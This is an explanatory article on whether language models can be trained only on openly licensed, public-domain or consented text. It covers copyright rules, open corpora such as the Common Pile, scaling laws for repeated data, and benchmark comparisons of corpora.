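# Can capable AI models be trained only on consented or openly licensed data?

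## What it means for training data to be consented, openly licensed or in the public domain

Training data is the text, images, sound or code from which an AI model learns. Most leading models are trained mainly on data from the public web, where copyright covers most of what people post and hardly anyone has agreed to AI training. Writers, artists and publishers have objected, some of them in court. Some researchers and companies have instead tried building models only from works that nobody owns, works that anyone may use for any purpose, or works whose owners specifically agreed to AI training. How good such models are, and how good they could get, is an empirical question. People often confuse it with a legal question (may a developer use a work without asking?) and a political one (would a model be more legitimate, or easier to govern, if everyone behind its data had agreed?).

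In March 2026, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, reported that generative AI depends on vast quantities of human-made content, often used without explicit consent or payment, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

### How a model learns from text, and why the text came from the web

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, of which modern models have billions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets these numbers. Software first turns the text into tokens, which stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network takes in a passage and predicts each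 token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", where training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Over billions or trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of style.

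This works without anyone labelling the text, since the text supplies both the question and the answer. Almost any writing will do, and for years training on more of it reliably produced better models, provided that the number of parameters and the computing power grew too. The cheapest way to get this much writing is a web crawl, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl's archive for November 2026 alone holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Such scraped collections made up 82% by weight of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In *Questions for the Record*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), told the US Senate that the vast majority of the publicly accessible text used to train ChatGPT came from public sources such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia.

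Crawls also bring variety. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model needs everything from casual banter to scientific jargon to imitate the full range of human language. The Office calls it an open question how much data a developer needs, and it cites Apple researchers who found that quality mattered much more than quantity. If capability depends on volume, any rule that shrinks the corpus will make models less capable, but a smaller, better-chosen corpus might sacrifice little if quality matters more.

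### Copyright and its exceptions

Copyright gives the maker of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, with some exceptions. It arises as soon as the work is recorded, on paper or on a disk, so it covers a forum comment as well as a novel. A developer who assembles a corpus copies every work in it. The Copyright Office's view is that both this copying and the training that follows fall under the owner's right of reproduction, so the developer needs either permission or an exception.

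The main American exception is fair use. It lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances, and courts decide case by case after weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the work's market or value

Instead of fair use, the European Union has a written rule on text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for this purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A separate article covers scientific research by universities, libraries and similar bodies, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. EU law therefore defines the legal effect of an owner's objection,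 which fair use does not.

### Six levels of permission

At the weakest level, a developer takes any data it can get, whether or not the owner agrees. The standard example is Books3, a set of 196,640 books taken from an unauthorised file-sharing source and included in the Pile, a corpus used to train a number of language models. Developers often describe their data as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office warns that this may mean only that the data was on the internet.

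A stricter rule lets the developer use everything except the work of people who object in a recognised way. They usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. Compliance is voluntary in most places. Altman pointed to Common Crawl as a source that respects such signals, and OpenAI lets site owners block its own crawler, GPTBot. Under this rule silence counts as permission, even from people who don't know that crawlers exist. In the House of Lords (2024) inquiry into large language models, the picture agency Getty Images described opt-outs as a policy of "ask for forgiveness later" and said they conflict with a law that requires permission first. A licensing body for publishers added that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has already learned. The newspaper group DMG Media said that owners cannot always tell whether a crawler is collecting pages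 for a search engine or a training set, and that they lose readers if they block a search crawler by mistake.

Works in the public domain have no copyright, because it expired, never applied or the owner gave it up. Examples include *Pride and Prejudice* and text that US federal employees write as part of their work. For American books, the publication-year cutoff for the public domain moves forward by a year each January. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. The cutoff was 1929 when a team from EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and other institutions gathered that text.

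The owner of an openly licensed work keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance to use, change and share the work for any purpose, often on condition that they credit the author. The most familiar example is Wikipedia's text, which is under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA. CC BY and the MIT software licence are also open licences. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations are not open, and Kandpal and colleagues left out works that carry them.

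A publisher or platform can also license its holdings to one developer, usually for money. In its evidence to the Lords inquiry, OpenAI (2024) named the news agency Associated Press as a partner of this kind.

The strongest level of consent is an individual author's agreement to AI training specifically, and examples are scarce. The closest example in OpenAI's evidence is its "human trainers", who knowingly provide material for its models. Their situation differs from that of a novelist who agrees to let a finished book be used for training.

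The ranking of these levels is imperfect. Public-domain works rank above opt-out data because the law doesn't require permission to use them, even though nobody has consented to their use.

### Lawful, licensed and consented

For example, a biologist who published an article under CC BY in 2010 chose a licence that allows any use that credits her. Kandpal and colleagues note that most open licences extend to "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised", which seems broad enough to cover training. But she is unlikely to have had language models in mind, and they concede that an open licence does not necessarily mean that the work's owner thought about this use. Crediting her is also difficult because, although a dataset can easily list its authors, tracing a model's output back to the articles that shaped it is still a research problem. The article is openly licensed, but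 whether she consented to training depends on how far consent requires her to have foreseen that use.

People who post on forums give less meaningful consent. Answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, carry a CC BY-SA licence under the site's terms, which few people read before posting. On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, a comment inherits the licence of the project it belongs to, so someone who reports a bug in another person's project licenses the report on terms the project's owner chose. The Common Pile includes both kinds of post, as its rules allow.

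With an out-of-copyright novel there is neither a licence nor consent, and the use is lawful all the same. Jane Austen died in 1817.

Conversely, a scholar who signed her copyright over to a journal may be happy to have a model trained on her paper but no longer have the right to permit it. A news agency, however, can usually license its staff's stories without asking them.

Training on a work could be lawful even if its owner has refused consent. Desai and Riedl (2024), a law professor and a computer scientist, argue in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* that scraping a page for training should count as fair use unless the page is behind a paywall, whatever its robots.txt file or terms of service say. They think the case for fair use is much weaker for pirated books, where it rests on "precarious grounds", because their test is how the developer obtained the copy. Courts may or may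 not adopt this test, but under it, a finding that training was lawful would be little evidence of the author's wishes.

A work may carry an open licence that its copyright owner never granted, because someone else redistributed it under that licence. This is called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several well-known sources, including the scholarly index OpenAlex, because they could not trust the licence labels. A dataset's licence may also cover only the compilation. FineWeb and Dolma, two large web corpora, are openly licensed in this way, but the copyright in each page remains with whoever wrote it. A developer can therefore download a dataset marked "open" and have no permission to use anything in it. The Common Pile paper says that its dataset may also include some text that falls outside its rules, such as a passage from an in-copyright book quoted in a government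 report.

### OpenAI's claim that leading models need copyrighted work

OpenAI set off much of the debate with a sentence in its written evidence to the Lords inquiry, dated 5 December 2023 and published the following month. The committee had asked what options there were for building models without copyrighted data. OpenAI replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Its only stated reason was that copyright now covers nearly everything people write or make, including photographs, blog and forum posts, fragments of software and government documents. It added that training on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that meet the needs of today's citizens. OpenAI gave no measurements to support either claim.

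The claim is narrower than it is often taken to be, because it concerns only copyrighted material, and much copyrighted material comes with permission. The 2010 article and the Associated Press stories that OpenAI pays for are all under copyright. A model trained wholly on CC BY text would therefore not refute the claim as written. The only alternative OpenAI considered was the poorest one available, century-old books and drawings. It passed over modern public-domain text, such as US government documents, and did not consider how much open licences and paid deals could supply together. In fairness, OpenAI was asked about "copyrighted data" and answered in the same terms.

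The House of Lords report changed the meaning of OpenAI's answer by joining its two halves. The remark about citizens' needs originally applied only to old books and drawings, but in the report it applies to any attempt to do without copyrighted works. The same report quotes the minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, who did not believe that infringing copyright was "a necessary precondition for developing successful AI". His statement and OpenAI's could both be true, because he was talking about infringement and OpenAI was talking about copyrighted material, which a developer can use without infringing copyright.

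Other companies and a trade body made related claims that need different evidence. Meta, Stability AI and Microsoft told the Lords that limits on data risked poorly performing or biased models, which is a claim about how much those limits would reduce model quality. In a later session published by the UK Parliament, Matthew Sinclair, of the technology trade body CCIA, called it "obviously impractical" to strike a licensing deal with every web page. His claim is about the difficulty of getting permission, and it could be right even if a model trained on a much smaller, fully permitted corpus performed well.

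OpenAI's claim is more worth testing if "unlicensed" replaces "copyrighted". That version contains two claims, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's two phrases. The first is that nobody can build a useful model without unlicensed data. A useful model here is one that answers questions, summarises documents or writes code well enough for people to choose it for real work. Evidence on this claim includes inventories of open text and experiments that train identical models on different corpora or remove the pages of those who object. The second claim is that nobody can build a frontier model, meaning one that ranks with the best of its time, without unlicensed data. The evidence on this comes mainly from released models and how far they are behind the leading ones. The same two questions apply to image and music generators built on licensed work.

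Which models count as leading also changes over time. A model trained only on permitted data that matched the leading models of December 2023 would disprove the reworded claim as of the date OpenAI made it, but would still fall well short of the leading models of 2026.

### The benchmarks

Most of the comparisons use a few standard tests. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test still gets some answers right, so its score means little until it is compared with the score expected from guessing.

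| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options each | 25% |
| ARC | Answer school science questions, mostly with four options, in an Easy and a Challenge set | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene from four | 25% |
| PIQA | Pick the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task | 50% |
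| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions about everyday knowledge, with five options each | 20% |
| HumanEval | Write short Python programs that pass automatic tests | close to 0% |

A score of 55% on PIQA is barely better than chance, while 30% on HumanEval means the model wrote working programs for nearly a third of the problems. These tests distinguish between small research models fairly well. They are much less useful near the frontier, where the strongest models score close to the maximum on several of them, and two models with nearly equal scores may differ widely in what they can do.

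## How much openly licensed and public-domain text exists, and what is in it

The best guide to how much permitted text exists is the text that people have already gathered to train language models. The table compares five such corpora. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the most multilingual one, which the French company PleIAs built. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest.

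| Corpus | Size | Languages | Main contents | Licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB, 228 billion tokens | English | 12 sources, including law, science, books and code | Public domain and open licences, plus Hacker News posts that have no open licence |
| KL3M | 3 TB, 1.2 to 1.35 trillion tokens | English | Almost entirely government documents | No share-alike licences such as CC BY-SA, so no Wikipedia |
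| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB, 2 trillion tokens | Nine with at least 10 billion tokens each, and many smaller ones | Government and financial records, old books and newspapers, science, code | Public domain, CC BY, CC BY-SA, MIT and similar |
| Common Pile v0.1 | 7.6 TB raw, 1.8 TB cleaned | English | 30 sources, including code, patents and science | Open Definition, and no text written by AI |
| German Commons | 155 billion tokens | German | 41 sources, mostly old newspapers and books | Open Definition, relying on labels from established providers |

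Adding up the rows would count some text more than once, because Gienapp and colleagues started from the German part of Common Corpus and several of the corpora contain US government records.

Papers also give different token counts for the same corpus. Langlais and colleagues put the Common Pile at 1 trillion tokens, and Gienapp and colleagues put it at more than 2 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models on it, both called Comma, using data that averaged about four bytes per token. At that rate, the raw files contain about 1.9 trillion tokens and the cleaned text about 460 billion. The 1 trillion figure matches the length of the first Comma training run, which went through the cleaned text a little more than twice on average. A developer who accepts the team's cleaning therefore has about 460 billion tokens before having to repeat data.

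These totals are minimums. Langlais and colleagues write that Common Corpus is still far from covering all the open text available, and that major open sources have surprisingly little visibility online. They found that less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a web corpus, overlapped with Common Corpus. One reason is that they gathered large sets of PDFs, whereas web crawls mostly pick up HTML pages, such as a paper's abstract rather than its full text.

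### Building the Common Pile

Kandpal and colleagues took their licence rule from the Open Definition, the Open Knowledge Foundation's standard for open licences. For code, they used the Blue Oak Council's list of approved licences, and if a repository had several licences, every one had to qualify.

Much of the work was finding institutions that publish text in bulk and label it reliably, such as the US Government Publishing Office and the medical archive PubMed Central. The preprint server arXiv releases every abstract under CC0, a dedication to the public domain, so the team could take all 2.5 million. But authors choose the licence for their full papers, and only about 321,000 of those qualified.

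Openly licensed text was harder to identify on the open web. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those then available, for pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. A marker doesn't establish that the whole page is openly licensed, since it may apply only to a photograph in an article under ordinary copyright. So people checked the 1,000 domains that contributed the most text and kept the 537 where the licence covered all of it. This left 51 million pages, of which 6.9 million passed the later quality filters.

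This procedure certainly missed open pages. A small blog under CC BY could be included only if its domain was among the top 1,000. Many sites show their licence as an image badge, which text-searching software tends to overlook, and others use wording such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms". Kandpal and colleagues say they found no reliable way to identify licensed text automatically. The work of checking licences therefore partly limits how much open web text can be collected.

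YouTube lets people upload videos under CC BY. The team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original speech, then used Whisper, a speech recognition model, to transcribe 1.1 million videos totaling over 470,000 hours. After cleaning, the transcripts came to less than 5 billion tokens, about 1% of the corpus.

Cleaning removed three-quarters of the raw text. Most of the loss was code, which shrank from 4.8 TB to 0.26 TB because the team kept only files that were written in one of 15 programming, scripting or markup languages and that a classifier rated as educational and well documented. So about three-fifths of the advertised size is code that the team did not train on.

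### Licence laundering and collection licences

In a typical case of licence laundering, a fan wiki publishes song lyrics under CC BY-SA without the songwriters' agreement. Kandpal and colleagues removed wikis that seemed to contain a lot of such material. They also rejected entire sources, including, besides OpenAlex, the transcript collection YouTube-Commons and a dump of Hacker News posts on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

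Langlais and colleagues selected papers for Common Corpus's science collection by the licences listed in OpenAlex, which they say largely made the collection possible. Kandpal and colleagues object that OpenAlex is known to give wrong licences, and that Common Corpus lacks full licence records for individual documents in some sources. Langlais and colleagues say they provide this information for "the vast majority of the corpus".

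The German Commons falls somewhere in between. It applied stricter licensing and quality rules to the German part of Common Corpus, which cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion, but doesn't report how much of the cut was due to licences. Yet it kept YouTube-Commons, which supplies 14.5 billion tokens, or 9% of the corpus, and a little text from OpenAlex. The paper acknowledges that trusting licence labels without an audit risks errors, but defends doing so because open German text is scarce and most of the providers are institutions such as national libraries. A team's tolerance for doubtful labels can therefore change the size of its corpus considerably.

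A dataset's licence label can be accurate even if the licence covers only the collection and not the documents in it. The web corpora FineWeb, Dolma and TxT360 are released under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which lets anyone reuse the compilation if they credit whoever compiled it. This does not mean that a blogger whose page is in FineWeb has licensed that page.

Checking individual licences also shrinks the supply of scientific papers. The Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus covers 81.1 million articles under ODC-By, but the authors' copyright in those articles remains. Kandpal and colleagues started from peS2o, a cleaned subset of the corpus, checked each paper's licence, and kept 6.3 million. Licences explain only part of the drop, because peS2o already excluded papers that were very short, badly scanned or not in English.

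### What is plentiful and what is scarce

The cleaned Common Pile is reasonably representative of open English text. The token counts below assume four bytes per token. The last column shows how many times the first Comma model trained on each kind of text in its main training phase.

| Kind of text | Size (GB) | Tokens (billions) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 661 | 165 | 0.25 |
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 351 | 88 | 1 to 6 |
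| Code | 260 | 65 | 2 |
| Old books | 137 | 34 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Technical forums and chat | 135 | 34 | 6 |
| Law and government | 128 | 32 | 0.25 to 6 |
| Wikis | 71 | 18 | 4 to 6 |
| Web pages with a Creative Commons licence | 58 | 15 | 6 |
| Video transcripts | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Open textbooks and academic books | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Datasets of questions and other tasks | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| News | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 6 |

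More than a third of the text is patents. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and found that a source's size had little to do with how useful it was, so they used only a quarter of the patents and went through Wikipedia six times.

Most of this text is open for institutional reasons. US federal employees' official writing has no copyright, research funders require open access, and programmers have long shared their code. No comparable custom covers what people write about their own lives. Kandpal and colleagues say personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented, and the models' scores reflect this. The closest thing to casual conversation in the Common Pile is probably two decades of chat logs from users of Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Foodista, the dataset's dedicated recipe site, contributes 0.08 GB.

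Recent news is scarcer still. The team found 20 outlets that publish under CC BY or CC BY-SA, including Global Voices, Meduza and the Tasnim News Agency. Their articles total around 60 million tokens. News makes up 47% of the German Commons, but nearly all of it comes from historical archives, so the corpus has far more news from the nineteenth century than from the twenty-first. The largest archive covers newspapers from 1671 to 1994, while Wikinews, the main source of current reporting, provides about 10 million tokens.

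Fiction has a similar problem with age. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests involved creative writing, such as stories, role-play and poems. They argue that their collection of books and periodicals can help with such requests. It contains a lot of literature, including about 2 million volumes from the Internet Archive, but all of it is old enough that its copyright has expired.

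Much less open text exists in languages other than English. The whole German Commons has about half as many tokens as the 300 billion OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and only 0.5% of it is scientific text. In Common Corpus, only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each, and most of the world's languages have less open text than that.

The supply of openly licensed text is growing. About half of the Common Pile, some 3.8 TB, dates from 2020 or later, judging by the sources with reliable dates. But access can get worse. Stack Exchange stopped posting its data to the Internet Archive in July 2024, and its new export tool left out many questions still on the site, so for the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues had to combine the last official release with copies that volunteers had uploaded.

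### What repeated text is worth

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A training run of that length would take 18 passes through Common Corpus, or 78 through the cleaned Common Pile. The value of open text therefore depends a good deal on how much a model gains from training on the same text repeatedly.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early study of how well repeated text can substitute for new text. They trained about 400 models on a web corpus called C4, varying the model's size and the number of passes, and measured the loss, or how badly each model predicted unseen text. The first few repeats were almost as useful as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens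 once. If that holds at larger scales, four passes over the cleaned Common Pile would be almost as useful as about 1.8 trillion tokens of new text, and four passes over Common Corpus almost as useful as about 8 trillion.

For longer runs they assumed that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated with this formula:

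D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have helped the model as much as all the passes together. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at 15.39 from 182 training runs. On this estimate, each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

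Training for 36 trillion tokens on a corpus of 2 trillion unique tokens, roughly the size of Common Corpus, takes 18 passes, so R is 17. The exponential term is e^(−17/15.39), or 0.331, which makes the 17 extra passes equivalent to 15.39 × 0.669 = 10.3 passes over fresh data. Adding the first pass gives 11.3, so the run would be equivalent to training on 11.3 × 2 trillion = 22.6 trillion fresh tokens, about 63% of 36 trillion. More passes can't close the gap, because the formula has a ceiling of U × (1 + R\*), which is 32.8 trillion here. The same calculation for the cleaned Common Pile gives only 7.5 trillion, practically at its ceiling.

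Later work has changed the constant considerably. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the same formula to their own runs and to the 2023 runs. They also varied weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by keeping a model's parameters small.

| Where the constant comes from | R\* | 2 trillion tokens read 18 times are worth |
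|---|---|---|
| New runs, normal weight decay | 7.75 | 15.8 trillion |
| New runs, strong weight decay | 13.97 | 21.7 trillion |
| Original 2023 estimate | 15.39 | 22.6 trillion |
| 2023 runs, refitted | 23.82 | 26.3 trillion |
| 2023 runs, refitted with a discount for oversized models | 38.71 | 29.5 trillion |

Refitting the 2023 runs gives a different answer partly because Muennighoff and colleagues took their baseline, the law for data read only once, from another team's experiments, and it fit their own single-pass runs poorly. But a range of 16 to 30 trillion is too wide for me to rely on any single figure in it.

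A deeper flaw is that the formula cannot represent harm from repetition. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which they could see this happening, and noted that the formula predicted far better performance than they got from a model trained on its data 44 times.

Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens as fresh and then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant, so it grows with model size. This version fits the repeated runs much better, and strong weight decay cuts P by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that a shortage of unique data hurts larger models more. They reduced the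 damage by hiding random tokens in the input during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

None of these experiments came close to the scale of the example. The 2023 runs stopped at 900 billion tokens in total, a fortieth of the example's 36 trillion. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and 16 passes, and Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens. Small differences between formulas become large when extrapolated this far. With normal weight decay, the simplest version of the Lovelace law implies that 18 passes over 2 trillion tokens are no better than one pass once a model reaches around 100 billion parameters. The most detailed version, which fits the small runs slightly better, puts that threshold at around 7 billion.

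Real training runs don't repeat everything equally, either. To train the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens, the team went through its whole data mixture about twice. It used some small sources 16 times but only about half of the patents. Kandpal and colleagues think this much repetition probably hurt the model's performance. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) proposes a law for mixtures in which only one scarce kind of text repeats, which is closer to Comma's situation.

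Finally, the 22.6 trillion "fresh" tokens in the example are more government records, old newspapers and code. Training a model on the same patent eighteen times doesn't teach it how people talk about football. Other material can sometimes replace missing text, though. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code and saw no drop in its average score on language tasks. Scores fell quickly when code made up more than half.

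## Experiments that train identical models on different corpora

The size of a corpus is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it, so researchers measure this by training several models that differ only in their training text and giving them the same tests.

Released models are much harder to compare, because they also differ in size, length of training and many smaller settings, which can matter as much as the data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of the web corpus C4, and it averaged 50.6% on eleven tests. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 54.8% for a model of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens of C4. The four-point difference came from the training recipe, but anyone who didn't know that both models were trained on C4 might easily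 have attributed it to the data.

A controlled comparison uses the same training recipe and the same amount of computation for each model. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so models with the same N and D need about the same amount of computation. Two teams have compared open corpora with ordinary web text in this way. Both trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, one team on 28 billion tokens per model and the other on 300 billion.

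### Seven corpora at 28 billion tokens

In the smaller experiment, reported in the Common Pile paper, Kandpal and colleagues compared their corpus with three earlier open ones (the Open License Corpus, KL3M and Common Corpus) and three that contain unlicensed text (OSCAR, FineWeb and the Pile). OSCAR is lightly filtered web text, FineWeb is carefully filtered web text, and the Pile combines web pages, books, papers and code from 22 sources. For the Common Pile, they used the cleaned and reweighted mixture on which the Comma models were trained.

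Two of the seven tests are new. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and SocialIQA covers how people behave in everyday situations. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | KL3M | Open License Corpus | Common Corpus | Comma mixture | The Pile | OSCAR | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | 25 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
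| HellaSwag | 25 | 29.9 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
| Mean | 29.0 | 34.2 | 35.3 | 35.7 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

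The last row is the plain mean of the seven scores. The paper's averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test, Winogrande. The team otherwise left Winogrande out because the Common Pile contains that dataset.

The Comma mixture beat the other open corpora on every test, often by several points. It also tied with FineWeb on ARC and had the highest MMLU score, which Kandpal and colleagues think may reflect its large share of scientific text. But the MMLU lead was only 0.4 points, a difference that sampling error alone could produce on a test of roughly 14,000 questions, and every model scored less than five points above guessing.

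The model trained on the mixture averaged 3.2 points below the one trained on FineWeb. Nine-tenths of this gap comes from three tests of everyday knowledge, where the mixture's model trailed by 8.3 points (HellaSwag), 7.6 (PIQA) and 4.0 (CommonsenseQA). Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on the everyday subjects that the Common Pile covers poorly.

A side experiment gives this explanation some support. Datasets of questions and other tasks make up about half a percent of the mixture, and the team trained another model without them in case they gave the original an unfair advantage. The mean score fell by only 0.7 points, but HellaSwag fell by 2.3. If so little text can make that much difference, a modest amount of the right kind of open text might recover part of the gap. However, each model was trained only once, and the CommonsenseQA score rose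 by 1.2 points without these datasets, so some of the movement is probably noise.

The mixture had another advantage. The team weighted its sources using small models scored on these same tests, which in effect tuned the mixture to them. FineWeb's developers also used these tests to choose their filters, but the builders of the other corpora presumably did not. The mixture's lead over the Pile and Common Corpus may therefore be somewhat inflated, while the comparison with FineWeb is fairer.

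### Nine corpora at 300 billion tokens

Nezhurina and colleagues built open-sci-ref, a set of reference models for judging datasets and training methods. The second version, open-sci-ref-0.02, appeared in 2026 and covers nine corpora, including the Comma mixture and the English part of Common Corpus. For each corpus, the team trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. All models of a given size had the same architecture, tokenizer and training settings.

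The team chose the settings by experimenting with C4 and FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb limited to pages that a classifier rated as educational, and didn't retune them for the other corpora. This avoided giving any corpus extra tuning, but the team acknowledges that the settings may suit those two web corpora better than others.

The table gives the average score of the largest models on eleven tests. The team trained on a trillion tokens for only three of the corpora.

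| Corpus | Contents | 300 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | Filtered web text, some of it rewritten by AI | 64% | 67% |
| DCLM | Filtered web text | 59% | 64% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 57% | 60% |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly open text, much of it written by AI | 56% | – |
| HPLT 2.0 | Web text | 56% | – |
| SlimPajama | Web pages, books and code | 55% | – |
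| The Pile | Web pages, books, papers and code | 54% | – |
| Comma mixture | Open text | 50% | – |
| Common Corpus (English) | Open text | 47% | – |

Random guessing would score about 31%. The model trained on the Comma mixture scored 7 points below the one trained on FineWeb-Edu and 14 below the one trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ. These differences are large for models of this size, because training on more than three times as many tokens raised the FineWeb-Edu model's average by only 3 points and the DCLM model's by 5.

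The bottom two places in the ranking are fairly secure. Nezhurina and colleagues recalculated the ranking eleven times, leaving out a different test each time, and the Comma mixture and Common Corpus always came eighth and ninth. But they trained only one model of each size on each corpus, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs, and differences of a point or so mean little.

Four of the eleven tests have not appeared earlier. In COPA, the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event; in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage; in Winogrande, it chooses the person or thing that fits a gap in a sentence; and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a short text. These are the results, in percent, for FineWeb-Edu and the three corpora assembled with licences in mind.

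| Test | Guessing | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma mixture | Common Corpus (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 77 | 72 | 63 | 61 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 48 | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 67 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| COPA | 50 | 82 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 42 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| PIQA | 50 | 77 | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 65 | 73 | 62 | 62 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
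| Winogrande | 50 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 21 | 49 | 21 | 19 |
| MMLU | 25 | 26 | 39 | 27 | 25 |

The first five rows, which cover school science and everyday cause and effect, account for five-sixths of the Comma mixture's deficit against FineWeb-Edu. The two models score almost the same on LAMBADA and Winogrande. CommonsenseQA and MMLU don't distinguish the corpora, since both models were practically guessing, and a model can get about 62% on BoolQ by always answering yes.

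Among the permitted corpora, only MixtureVitae comes close to FineWeb-Edu, with an average one point lower. That is mainly because it contains a lot of instruction and reasoning text, much of it written by AI, and its licence rule is looser than the Common Pile's. Its average also depends on its CommonsenseQA and MMLU scores. On the other nine tests it averages 59%, closer to the Comma mixture's 56% than to FineWeb-Edu's 64%.

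Scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA can jump suddenly. In the first edition of open-sci-ref, the model trained on a trillion tokens of DCLM scored 24% on MMLU and 19% on CommonsenseQA. In the second edition, a model of the same size trained on the same corpus and number of tokens scored 40% and 47%. Small models often fail at multiple-choice questions until they learn the format, and Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that text resembling instructions helps them learn it. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the format as much as knowledge.

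Claims about which middle-ranking corpus is best also warrant caution. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) reported that its corpus surpassed FineWeb-Edu on ten tests, which excluded CommonsenseQA. On the 2026 scores for the same tests, MixtureVitae is 3.5 points behind. Those scores come from open-sci-ref, four of whose researchers also worked on MixtureVitae.

### Why the two experiments leave different impressions

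Kandpal and colleagues concluded that their mixture was a strong candidate in general, whereas Nezhurina and colleagues found a large gap between it and the web corpora. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baselines. In Kandpal's experiment, the mixture beat four of the six corpora it was compared with, including three open ones, and roughly matched a fifth. In Nezhurina's, seven of the eight other corpora did better than the mixture.

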